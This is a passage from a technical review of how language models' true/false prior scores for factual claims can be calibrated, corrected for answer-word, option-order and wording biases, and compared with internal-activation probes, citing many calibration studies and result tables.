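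If prior scores behave in the same way, a score of 0.9 is too high for claims about obscure subjects and too low for claims about famous ones. A single correction fitted on a mixture of both would then leave errors in both directions, even if the average looked right. Separate corrections for easy and hard subjects would avoid this, if the system can tell them apart before it knows the answer.

The closest part of the study to claim verification uses HaluEval, a set of questions with ready-made answers, half of them deliberately false. The models rated these answers without written reasoning but with a short passage as context. They were overconfident here too, but in a different sense, because Michael and colleagues subtract the share of correct answers, about 52%, from the average confidence. A positive result shows that the models tend to accept the answers they are given. A model that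 rated every answer at 0.7 would be overconfident by this measure, even though none of its ratings would be extreme.

The other figures transfer less well to claims. When a model rates an answer it chose, it is rating the option it finds most likely, so its confidence should rarely fall far below a half. A claim from outside can be one the model would never have chosen. Models also rate an answer more highly when it is presented as their own, as Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found. These studies can therefore indicate which models express uncertainty sensibly, but they do not give a calibration figure for prior scores. Neither includes GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

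### What a high score is worth

With labelled claims, a developer can find out what a score means in practice. Hou and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's prior scores for labelled sentences from 120 machine-written biographies. They sorted the scores into five ranges and counted how often true and false sentences fell into each. Dividing the two shares gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a claim is true, here for three base rates:

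| Prior score | Share of true sentences | Share of false sentences | Likelihood ratio | Base rate 20% | Base rate 50% | Base rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.2 | 12% | 30% | 0.40 | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 10% | 15% | 0.67 | 14% | 40% | 73% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 8% | 13% | 0.62 | 13% | 38% | 71% |
| 0.9 or more | 65% | 32% | 2.03 | 34% | 67% | 89% |

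Almost a third of the false sentences had a score of 0.9 or more. Such a score therefore only doubles the odds, and at even odds the claim is 67% likely to be true. Someone who took a score of 0.95 literally would multiply the odds by 19. (One sentence in the paper assigns the 65% to false sentences, which contradicts its own table.)

Every score range below 0.9 has a likelihood ratio under 1, so in this sample a score of 0.8 was evidence against a claim, even though it looks like mild support.

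The base rate can outweigh the score. If 80% of incoming claims are true, the odds that a claim is true start at 4 to 1. A high score raises them to about 8 to 1, or 89%. A score under 0.2 lowers them to 1.6 to 1, or 62%, so a system that rejected every claim with a low score would be wrong about most of the claims it rejected. In BingCheck, the set of chatbot claims of which almost 99% are true, a claim with the same low score would still be about 97% likely to be true. If only 20% of claims are true, most claims with even the highest scores are false.

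Srey and colleagues measured this effect for their reversed question by varying the share of false claims from 10% to 90%. When the formula assumed even odds, the ECE rose from about 0.1 on the balanced set to 0.4 at the extremes. Adding the logarithm of the true base-rate odds to E lowered the ECE to as little as 0.04. AUROC did not change, because the correction adds the same amount to E for every claim.

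The base rate usually comes from a labelled sample of the claims the system receives. The sample can be fairly small. If 80 of 100 checked claims are true, the standard error is 4 percentage points. Changing the base rate by that much, to 76% or 84%, would change the 89% in the table only to about 87% or 91%.

### Fitting a curve instead of a table

A table like this needs many labelled claims, because each row depends only on the claims that fall into its range. If a row has 50 claims and two thirds of them are true, the standard error of that proportion is about 7 percentage points. Chance may explain why claims with scores between 0.7 and 0.9 were true slightly less often than claims with scores between 0.4 and 0.7, but the method also doesn't guarantee that claims with higher scores are more likely to be true.

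A curve with one or two adjustable numbers uses the data more economically. Temperature scaling has one. Platt scaling has two, a and b:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·d + b))

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses this form for pass-or-fail outcomes, and true or false is also a two-way outcome. The program chooses a and b to make the labels in the sample as probable as possible. The factor a stretches or compresses the scores, as a temperature of 1/a does. The constant b moves all the scores up or down, so Platt scaling, unlike temperature scaling, can correct a lean towards "True".

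Suppose the fit gives a = 0.4 and b = −0.7. A raw score of 0.98 has a d of 3.89, so ad + b is 0.86 and the corrected score is 0.70, compared with 0.83 under temperature scaling alone. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.33, so a claim is probably false when the model gives the two words equal probability.

The constant b also depends on the base rate, the share of claims in the sample that are true. If that share was 50% but 80% of the new claims are true, the developer has to add the logarithm of 4, or 1.39, to b, which raises the corrected score of 0.70 to 0.90. Without this step, even a curve that fit the sample well would give wrong probabilities for the new claims from the start. As long as a is positive, none of these changes affects the ranking of the claims, so recalibration cannot help a model that lacks the knowledge to tell true claims from false ones.

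### Carrying a correction to other claims and models

Adjusting for the base rate is enough only if the scores of true claims and of false claims are each distributed as before. The topics or style of the claims may also change. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, distinguishes these cases. If the mix of texts changes but any given text is as likely to be correct as before, a developer can give more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new material. This requires the old sample to contain every kind of text found in the new one, so a sample of biographies cannot be reweighted to represent claims about chemistry.

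Hou and colleagues nevertheless reused their table for Llama 3 and for two other datasets, which include many claims about science. They report how well the final results ranked and classified the statements, but not how well calibrated those results were, so we can't tell whether a high score still doubled the odds in the new setting.

Direct measurements exist for related tasks. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fits a table of corrections to a model that makes decisions about short texts, then alters the texts. Converting them to capital letters, which left their content unchanged, lowered the model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 0.17 to 0.26. The original table brought the error back to 0.17, while a table fitted on the altered texts brought it to 0.12, so the original achieved 63% of the possible improvement. For a second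 model, trained specifically for the task, the figure was below 40%.

Confidence scores can be less reliable when the subject changes. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), the language model Mistral-7B was clearly overconfident on unfamiliar data. Temperature scaling removed only part of the error, and the highest scores remained too high. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a correction based on token probabilities, transferred from one set of maths problems to another, gave worse results than the raw probabilities. Both papers tested confidence in answers rather than claims, and mathematics differs from factual recall, so it is uncertain how large the errors would be in fact verification.

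A correction fitted on claims from another source may therefore help, help only a little, or do harm. A developer can find out which by testing it on a modest number of labelled claims from the new source. The Brier score with the correction should be lower than both the score without it and the score from giving every claim the new base rate. The developer needs to repeat this check whenever the model or prompt changes.

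### Training for better confidence

Training can change the confidence itself, which could in principle improve the ranking as well as the numbers. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output to estimate whether the model knows the answer to a question. After training on trivia, it was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On Lambada, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, it gave low estimates throughout and had a Brier score of 0.43. Training on four kinds of task, including Lambada, reduced the score to 0.11. Like a fitted curve, the trained confidence was reliable only on material similar to its training data.

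Cacioli tried to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state its confidence as a more useful percentage. Before training, the model gave close to maximum confidence in 98% of its answers to trivia questions, although only 57% were right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 (chance is 0.5). The spread of probabilities for the first word of its answer was a better guide, with an AUROC of 0.70, and a probe of the model's internal activity did better still.

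For each of 2,000 questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers and turned the number of correct ones into a training target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. His preregistered plan used only questions whose most frequent answer was correct, so that the model would not learn false answers. AUROC fell to 0.51 and accuracy dropped by almost 8 percentage points, and under the plan's rules he had to stop.

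The failure came from how the training questions were selected. The model got most questions right either all ten times or never. Leaving out the questions it usually got wrong removed nearly all the low targets, so the model learned to give 95% whatever the question.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which he describes as an exploratory change from the registered plan. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.77. A control model trained with the same targets in random order stayed at 0.50, so the gain did not come merely from practising the format. The improved model almost always gave a confidence of either 95% or 5%. It was right 77% of the time when it gave 95% and 22% of the time when it gave 5%, so a developer would have to replace the two figures with 77% and 22% before using them as probabilities. Accuracy again fell by more than 7 points. On MMLU, a set of exam questions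 not used in training, AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

A shortage of low confidence also limits reinforcement learning, according to Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. One common scheme rewards a model for both the answer and the stated confidence c:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². This is smallest when the stated confidence c equals p, so honest confidence earns the highest expected reward. But the model learns only from the confidence values it produces, and the three models that Wang and colleagues examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, so the training had few low values to reward.

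Wang and colleagues address this by training the model on examples before reinforcement learning starts. The model first answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is the average of the share of correct answers to that question and the correctness of that response (1 or 0). If 20 of 50 answers are right, a correct response gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. They then select equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that low confidence is as common as high confidence. The model learns only the confidence from wrong responses, not the reasoning.

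They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions, several of them trivia:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other questions: ECE | Other questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Reward for answers and confidence | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
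| Balanced examples, then both rewards | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Training for correct answers alone made confidence slightly worse on questions outside mathematics. The full procedure improved both calibration and ranking without lowering accuracy, but most of the improvement in ranking was in mathematics. On other questions, AUROC rose by only about 5 points, and stated confidence still differed from actual accuracy by 18 points on average. The training also concerned the model's own answers, so a developer using such a model to score claims from other sources would still need labelled claims to measure its calibration on them.

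## What moves the answer besides the truth of the claim?

Some models favour one answer whatever the claim says. The wording of the claim, the order of the options and the asker's apparent opinion can also change the score. Whether a developer can correct such an influence depends on how much it varies between claims. To see why, split d, the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", into three parts:

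d = t + b + e

Here t comes from the model's knowledge about the claim, b is a bias shared by every claim, and e is a bias that varies from claim to claim. Recalibration can estimate b from labelled claims and subtract it, but it can't remove e because it works only from the total, d. A claim with a d of 2 gets the same corrected score whether the 2 comes from knowledge or from favourable wording, so e still distorts the ranking of claims.

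### A leaning towards "yes" or "no"

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, an effect of roughly 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. Five models, including GPT-4o, answered about 38,000 question variants based on legal texts in English, German and Polish. One version offered two options, such as "Valid" and "Void". Others asked "Is this clause valid?", or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was valid.

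In English, all five models rejected the statement more often when asked a plain yes/no question. GPT-4o chose the second option, such as "Void", for 1,265 of 3,394 texts but answered "no" for 2,145. The results in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. Braun concludes that in English the models tend to answer "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing.

The questions about disagreement don't support the last part of that conclusion. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means accepting that the clause is valid, so the number of "no" answers should be compared with the number of times the model chose "Valid". GPT-4o chose "Valid", the first option, 2,129 times but answered "no" here only 1,476 times, and the counts for the other four models also drop. Braun instead compares these answers with the counts for the second option. With the matching counts,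 the models lean towards rejecting the statement, answering "yes" to the question about disagreement and "no" to the other. Part of the effect may also come from the two-option question, which always listed "Valid" first. If models favour the first option, any other phrasing will seem to produce more rejections.

A model's leaning towards rejecting claims lowers its prior score on a True/False question. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar tendency with value statements, which models opposed more often when given only two possible answers than when given a graded scale.

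Newer models aren't all biased in the same direction. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short puzzles with words such as "probably" and "might", and turned off written reasoning wherever they could. In one puzzle, Savir is probably going to be at a party, and the question is whether it is true that he might be there (yes). In another, he might be there, and the question is whether he probably will be (no). The researchers also asked whether each conclusion is false, which reverses the correct answer.

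| Model | Accuracy when "yes" is correct | Accuracy when "no" is correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 94% | 10% | 55% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 29% | 89% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46% | 80% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57% | 82% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 64% | 75% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67% | 87% | 82% |

Overall accuracy hides the leaning because high accuracy on one kind of question offsets low accuracy on the other. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, for example, have almost the same overall accuracy but lean in opposite directions. (Overall accuracy gives more weight to the more common kinds of question, so it is not the midpoint of the two columns.) Hasan and colleagues therefore score each model by the lower of its accuracies on the two kinds of question. Always giving the same answer scores 0, and guessing at random scores 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5,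 and the best, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.67.

In fact verification, the two figures would be accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false ones. Suppose half the claims in a test set are true and half are false. A model that gets 95% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones right has the same mean accuracy, 75%, as a model that gets 75% of each right. But the first model accepts 45% of the false claims, while the second accepts 25%.

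A low result doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge. If a model scores every true claim at 0.45 and every false one at 0.20, it answers "False" each time and its worse accuracy is 0, although its ranking is perfect. Adding a constant to d would correct every answer. But the puzzles suggest that one constant is often not enough. On the easiest type of puzzle, 28 of the 29 models leaned towards "yes", while on the two hardest types about half leaned towards "no". For many models, then, the lean changes direction with the question, and this variation distorts the ranking.

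### Asking about the claim and its denial

The scores of a claim and its denial should add up to 1, as with the two claims about the village's population. A developer can check this without any labelled claims. According to *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, failed this check by answering "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

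A simple correction averages the claim's score with one minus the denial's score:

corrected score = (score of claim + 1 − score of denial) / 2

The effect depends on why the scores don't add up, as some invented numbers show:

| Situation | Claim | Denial | Sum | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model leans towards "True" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| The model knows nothing and answers "False" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
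| The model overlooks the word "not" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| The model has learned a common error | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

In the top row, the model labels both statements true. If the leaning raised each score by 0.25, the scores without it would be 0.65 and 0.35, and averaging recovers the 0.65. The second row could come from a prompt that tells the model to treat unverifiable claims as false, and the corrected score correctly favours neither answer. In the third row, averaging makes the estimate worse, because the model judged the claim correctly and misread only the denial, but the correction discards the correct judgement. In the bottom row, both scores are wrong, but the correction changes nothing because they agree perfectly.

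Averaging can also remove a leaning that varies from claim to claim, which recalibration can't, as long as the leaning affects a claim and its denial equally. If t is the part of d that depends on the claim's truth and b is the leaning, then d is t + b for the claim and −t + b for the denial. Half the difference is t, so the leaning cancels. Calculated this way, the pair 0.90 and 0.60 gives 0.71, slightly more than the simple average.

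Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran this check on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model released in August 2026, with reasoning turned off. The questions were about the right label for a text rather than facts from memory. For example, the model was given two sentences and asked whether it is true that the label is "entailment", meaning that the second follows from the first, and then whether it is true that the label is not "entailment". The sum of the two token-based scores differed from 1 by 0.29 on average. The model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs of questions and "yes" to both in only 4. When it stated its probabilities instead, the average difference was 0.12, and "yes" to both became more common than "no" to both (47 pairs against 10).

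The size of the miss varied by label. The scores for a label and its denial should sum to 1, but the sum was too low by 0.47 on average for "entailment" and missed by only about 0.1 for "contradiction". Exactly one of three labels applies to each text, so the scores for labels should average 0.33 and the scores for denials 0.67. They averaged 0.24 and 0.50. Averaging each label's score with one minus the score for its denial would have given a mean of 0.37, reducing the average error from 0.10 to 0.04.

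Earlier chatbots had similar trouble with stated percentages. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) found that GPT-4o's percentages for a claim and its denial added up to more than 10 points above or below 100% in 59 of 100 pairs. GPT-5 may do much better. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, it estimated the chances of Donald Trump and Joe Biden winning the same state, and its two estimates added up to almost exactly 100%, while people's missed by 25 points on average. However, this task paired rival candidates rather than a claim and its literal denial, so there was no "not" for GPT-5 to overlook.

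The wording of the denial strongly affects the answer. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?", which literally mean the same thing. Average accuracy was 52% with "incorrect" and 34% with "not correct", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 79% to 18%. One reason may be that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. Models also have trouble with double negatives. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 was consistent on only 50% of items with nested negations, compared with 84% for the next hardest category. If a claim already contains "not", it is safer to form the denial by removing that word than by adding another negative.

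### The order of the options

Many prompts list the answers as "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the order can change the model's answer. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) tested image-and-text models on statements about where objects are in a picture, about half of which were true. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "true" for 74% of the statements when "true" came first and 98.5% when "false" came first. LLaVA-NeXT-7B mostly chose whichever answer was labelled A, and only 36% of its true/false judgements stayed the same when the order changed, compared with 93% for Idefics2-8B.

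*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that the order of the options mostly had minor effects on recent chatbots' answers, except in GPT-5-mini. With yes/no questions, this model's answers shifted by up to 23 percentage points towards the option listed last. When it restated its answer in an open format, the shift was 16 points towards the option listed first.

A yes/no question mixes a model's bias towards a word with its bias towards that word's position in the list of options. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated the two by varying the order of the options and asking ten frontier models about both approval and opposition in a set of moral dilemmas. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards "no" and 0.21 towards the last option.

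A model can also pass the denial test with one set of answer words and fail it with another. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning barely leaned either way when it answered "yes" or "no". When Huang replaced those words with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced their order and meaning, the model leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42. A developer should therefore run the test in the same answer format the system will use.

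If the order of the options affects all claims equally and the program never changes it, the effect is part of b, and recalibration can remove it. Shuffling the options separately for each claim turns the same effect into noise, which makes the ranking of claims less reliable. Asking in both orders and averaging the results cancels a constant order effect without labelled claims, but requires a second call.

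### Paraphrases

In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) tested eight open models on statements built from Wikipedia facts. They made false statements by swapping in another item of the same kind, as in "Victor Hugo was born in China", and generated about eight paraphrases of each statement. The confidence scores separated true statements from false ones about equally well across sets of paraphrases, with differences of 5 to 10 percentage points at most.

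Scores for individual facts were less stable. Many hardly changed across paraphrases, but others had a standard deviation as high as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mahaut and colleagues took these scores from a trained probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, so they didn't directly measure how much the probabilities of "True" and "False" vary.

Scores for single claims can be unstable even when the overall ranking result for a set is stable. If a paraphrase raises some scores and lowers others at random, every version of the set contains about the same amount of noise and gets about the same result, but different claims are misranked each time. A test that compares only the overall results can therefore miss the instability.

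Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured how much a reasoning model's confidence in its own answers changed when they rephrased the question. Confidence based on how often repeated answers agreed changed by 0.16 on average. Token-based and stated confidence changed much less (about 0.03 for stated confidence), but only because both were nearly always close to 1. In a more limited comparison of nine other models, the smaller ones were more sensitive to rephrasing.

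Paraphrasing raises the scores of some claims and lowers those of others, so recalibration can't undo its effect. Averaging over several paraphrases can reduce the effect, but any error they all share remains. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applied a paraphrase-based score to FEVER claims with Qwen3-8B and reported better robustness in a preliminary experiment. Translation changes the wording even more. In the multilingual test by Srey and colleagues, the normalised score had an AUROC of 0.74 in English but 0.63 in Thai.

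### Vague and hedged wording

"The film was a success" is ambiguous, since it may be true if success means good reviews but false if it means ticket sales. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model lacks the relevant information, or that it has it but the claim has two readings. Recalibration can't distinguish these cases, and labelled examples don't help much if the people who label them disagree.

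Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence that vaguely worded texts also produce less consistent scores. In their data, 100 items each had labels from 100 people. The more those people disagreed about an item, the further Qwen3.8-27B's scores for a statement and its denial were from adding up to 1, with a rank correlation of 0.45. People can disagree for reasons other than vague wording, so this correlation doesn't isolate the effect of vagueness.

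Hedged claims have a definite meaning that models can miss. In the benchmark by Hasan and colleagues, the 29 models were right only 45% of the time on whether something that might happen is therefore probable, and 68% of the time on whether something probable is therefore certain. A model that treats "might" as "probably" may score "The drug might cause headaches" too low, because the claim requires headaches to be only a possible side effect, not a common one. The size of the error depends on the hedge, so a correction fitted on plain claims won't work for hedged ones.

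### Rare subjects and recent events

If a model has no information about a subject, t is close to zero and the leaning, b, determines the score. If b is 1.3, every claim about an unknown village scores about 0.79, whether it is true or false. For well-known subjects, a large t can outweigh the same leaning. Claims about obscure subjects can therefore rank above true claims about familiar ones in which the model has only moderate confidence.

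Two results fit this account, though neither study measured rarity directly. Mahaut and colleagues trained their probes on the Wikipedia statements and applied them to statements made from PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects. The models answered most of these questions wrongly. The probes' scores on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1 fell by 0.15 to 0.31, although the new sentence format may explain part of the drop. Matta and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and found that the model assigned almost full confidence to its answers, right or wrong. The AUROC was 0.60 for the normalised "True" score and 0.56 for stated confidence.

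Correcting separately for rare and well-known subjects requires a measure of rarity that doesn't depend on the model, such as Wikipedia page views. These corrections can fix the ranking between the two groups, so that a claim about an unknown village no longer outranks a familiar one just because of the model's leaning. They don't separate true claims from false ones among the unknown subjects.

Events after the end of the training data cause two kinds of error. If a claim is about something entirely new, such as an election held last month, the model has no knowledge of it, as with a claim about an unknown village. A claim about something that has changed is more dangerous, because the model's knowledge is out of date. If a company has since replaced Smith as chief executive, the model may still give "The chief executive is Smith" a score of 0.95 and the denial 0.05. Checking that the scores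 add up to 1 wouldn't reveal this error, and comparing paraphrases might not either.

Suppose 95 of 100 claims with a score of 0.95 were true when training ended, and 10 of those 95 have since become false. Recalibration on recently labelled claims would lower the score of the whole group to 0.85. The new score is right on average, but it doesn't show which 10 claims are outdated. Words such as "current" or "latest", or a date in the claim, are better clues that a claim may be outdated than the score is.

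### What the asker seems to believe

The question can also hint at the answer the asker expects. In Braun's experiment, asking "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" instead of "Is this clause valid?" raised the share of "yes" answers in English for all five models, by between 5 and 16 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 37% to 47%. Braun warns that "yes" is ambiguous after a negative question, so the hint may not account for all of the increase.

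Phrases such as "I believe that" can change what the question is about. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. When X was false, the models got 48% right on average across four phrases, including "I think" and "I am certain". Adding an instruction not to check the facts raised this to 81%. The models had often answered whether X was true instead of whether the speaker believed it.

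These results show that a model may judge a different statement from the one in the prompt, but they don't measure how far a stated belief changes a verdict on X itself. If a system gives the model "I believe the dam collapsed in 2023", the score could refer to the collapse or to the speaker's belief. Removing "I believe" before asking avoids this ambiguity.

A hint in the developer's own prompt accompanies every claim, so recalibration can remove its effect to the extent that it shifts all scores equally. Hints in users' texts are harder to correct because one user writes "surely" and another writes "I doubt that", which changes some scores and not others. The system has to correct for these hints in the text, before the model judges the claim. A knowledgeable user's opinion may be real evidence, but a prior score is meant to exclude evidence, so the system should leave the opinion out at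 this stage.

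## Does the answer report what the model holds inside?

A model's leanings, the order of the options and the wording all affect its answer. The model may still process the claim correctly and go wrong only when converting the result into a word. In that case, a prior score computed from the model's internal activity could be better than one computed from its answer. The same research bears on the philosophical question of whether a prior score is the model's degree of belief or just a number that tends to correlate with the truth.

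### Probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a separate, much simpler classifier that receives some of these numbers but not the text itself. To train one, a developer runs the model on claims labelled true or false, stores the activations and fits the probe to predict the labels. A linear probe computes

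probe score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

where h is the list of activations, w a list of weights of the same length and c a constant. The weights define a direction: moving the activations along it raises the score.

The prior score is also based on a weighted sum of activations. This sum, the logit difference d between "True" and "False", uses last-layer activations and weights the model learned while training to produce text. A probe instead uses weights fitted to truth labels, and it can use activations from earlier layers.

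A model's answer can differ sharply from what its internal activations encode. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from given premises. Half the conclusions were valid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on the model's internal activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for argument structures missing from the probe's training data.

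Most of that information was also present in the token probabilities. The difference between the logits of "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.89, but every value favoured "yes". Subtracting one constant raised accuracy to 81%. The main fault was therefore a shared bias, the b of the previous section, which recalibration can remove without access to the model's activations. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage almost disappeared (0.989 against 0.980). For developers, d is therefore a better baseline for a probe than the word the model writes.

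Villuri and colleagues tested logic, with all the premises in the prompt, so their result does not show how models handle facts from memory. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a comparison closer to fact verification, using Qwen2-7B on science questions, commonsense questions and FEVER claims. The probability of "True" had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, while a method that compares activations with the average activations for correct and incorrect answers reached 0.91 to 0.97.

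The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. There the probability of "True" scored 0.48, no better than guessing, while the internal method scored 0.93. When a model has learned a misconception, its output probabilities reproduce it. But the internal method learns from labelled examples. If these include misconceptions, it may have learned to recognise typical misconceptions, which is useful but isn't the same as finding a correct belief that the model holds despite its wrong answer.

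### Checking claims without a search

Vazhentsev and colleagues ran the broadest test of such methods, comparing 18 of them on nine datasets with about 53,000 claims. They used three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini). The datasets range from template sentences about cities to claims examined by professional fact-checkers, some in other languages.

Methods that use a model's internal activity often beat those that use its output probabilities. Across the three models and nine datasets, the probability of the claim's wording had an average AUROC of 0.688, and the average uncertainty about each next token had 0.614. The best earlier probe averaged 0.720, and INTRA, which Vazhentsev and colleagues propose, averaged 0.733. However, the output-probability methods measure how predictable the claim's wording is, and none of them uses the normalised score of "True" against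 "False". The comparison therefore doesn't show that probes beat that score.

Asking the model for a verdict did as well as the best earlier probe, with an AUROC of 0.720. The prompt included ten examples and asked for one or two sentences of explanation before "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the verdict was not strictly a bare judgement. Adding five search snippets to the prompt raised the AUROC to 0.775. If the program scored only the final word, these figures understate what the models could do, because a two-valued score can't rank claims that receive the same verdict.

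INTRA seems to recover part of what the search adds, but the average includes claims from PopQA, the question set that also supplied INTRA's training data. The first row of the table below excludes PopQA, and the rows after it show four datasets separately. The first three score columns are averages over the three small models.

| Claims | Stated verdict | Stated verdict with search | INTRA | GPT-4.1 without search |
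|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight datasets, without PopQA | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| PopQA: famous and obscure subjects | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Wild Hallucinations: mostly obscure subjects | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| AVeriTeC: claims from fact-checkers | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| X-Fact: claims in 25 languages | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Outside its training domain, INTRA did about as well as asking the model. The search scored higher than INTRA with every model except Llama, where both averaged 0.777. Without PopQA, the search scored higher with Llama too (0.78 against 0.76). With Phi-4-mini, two simpler probes beat INTRA by almost 4 points, but both did badly with Ministral, so a probe design that works on one model may fail on another.

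INTRA looks strongest on rare subjects. When Vazhentsev and colleagues divided the PopQA claims into five groups by the subject's popularity, INTRA ranked claims best in every group. The probability of the wording failed on the rarest subjects and improved with popularity, while the stated verdict did better on the rarest subjects than on more popular ones. But Llama had written the answers behind all the PopQA claims, in both the training and test sets, so INTRA was trained on the same model's mistakes. On Wild Hallucinations, which also covers obscure subjects, its lead over the stated verdict shrank from 20 points to 3.

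Model size mattered more than the method of reading the model. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, scored 0.840 without a search, higher than any small model scored with one. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to GPT-4.1's activations, so it couldn't be probed. Searching was still essential for the multilingual claims, where GPT-4.1 reached only 0.63. The small models often refused to give a verdict on non-English text, in up to 58% of cases.

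### How INTRA combines the layers

Earlier probes usually relied on one layer and one token, often the last. INTRA uses every token and about a third of the layers. The program presents the claim as the model's own reply to the request "Generate true statement" and records the activations. In each layer l, it combines the activations h of all the tokens into one list:

h(claim) = sum over tokens i of α(i) × h(i)

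The program learns the weights α, which add up to 1, from labelled claims, so the activations for a name or a date can count more than those for "the". A linear classifier then uses the combined list from that layer to estimate the probability p(l) that the claim is true.

A probability of 0.8 from one layer may correspond to 0.6 from another, so the program first maps each layer's probabilities onto a common scale, written q below. It then adds them up:

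INTRA score = c + sum over layers l of β(l) × q(p(l))

The weights β set how much each layer counts, and c is a constant. The method fits the classifiers on one part of the training data and β on another, so that a layer doesn't get a high weight just because its classifier memorised its training examples.

Of Llama's 32 layers, the middle ones gave the best results. AUROC was 0.78 with layers 11 to 22 and 0.74 with layer 16 alone, compared with 0.76 with all layers, 0.68 with only the last layers and 0.65 with only the earliest. The weak result for the last layers suggests that preparing to produce the next word partly displaces information about the claim.

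INTRA took 56 milliseconds per claim with Ministral, compared with 250 for a stated verdict and 950 for a verdict with a search. Its output is a weighted sum that can fall below 0 or above 1. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured only how well it ranks claims, so a system that needs a probability for Bayes' rule would have to recalibrate it first.

### Stated confidence has its own direction

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found little sign that a stated percentage is even a rough report of the internal information that a probe picks up. They had the models answer questions many times and fitted a linear probe to predict the share of correct answers. A second probe predicted the percentage a model gave when asked only to rate its chances. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained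 up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions and up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

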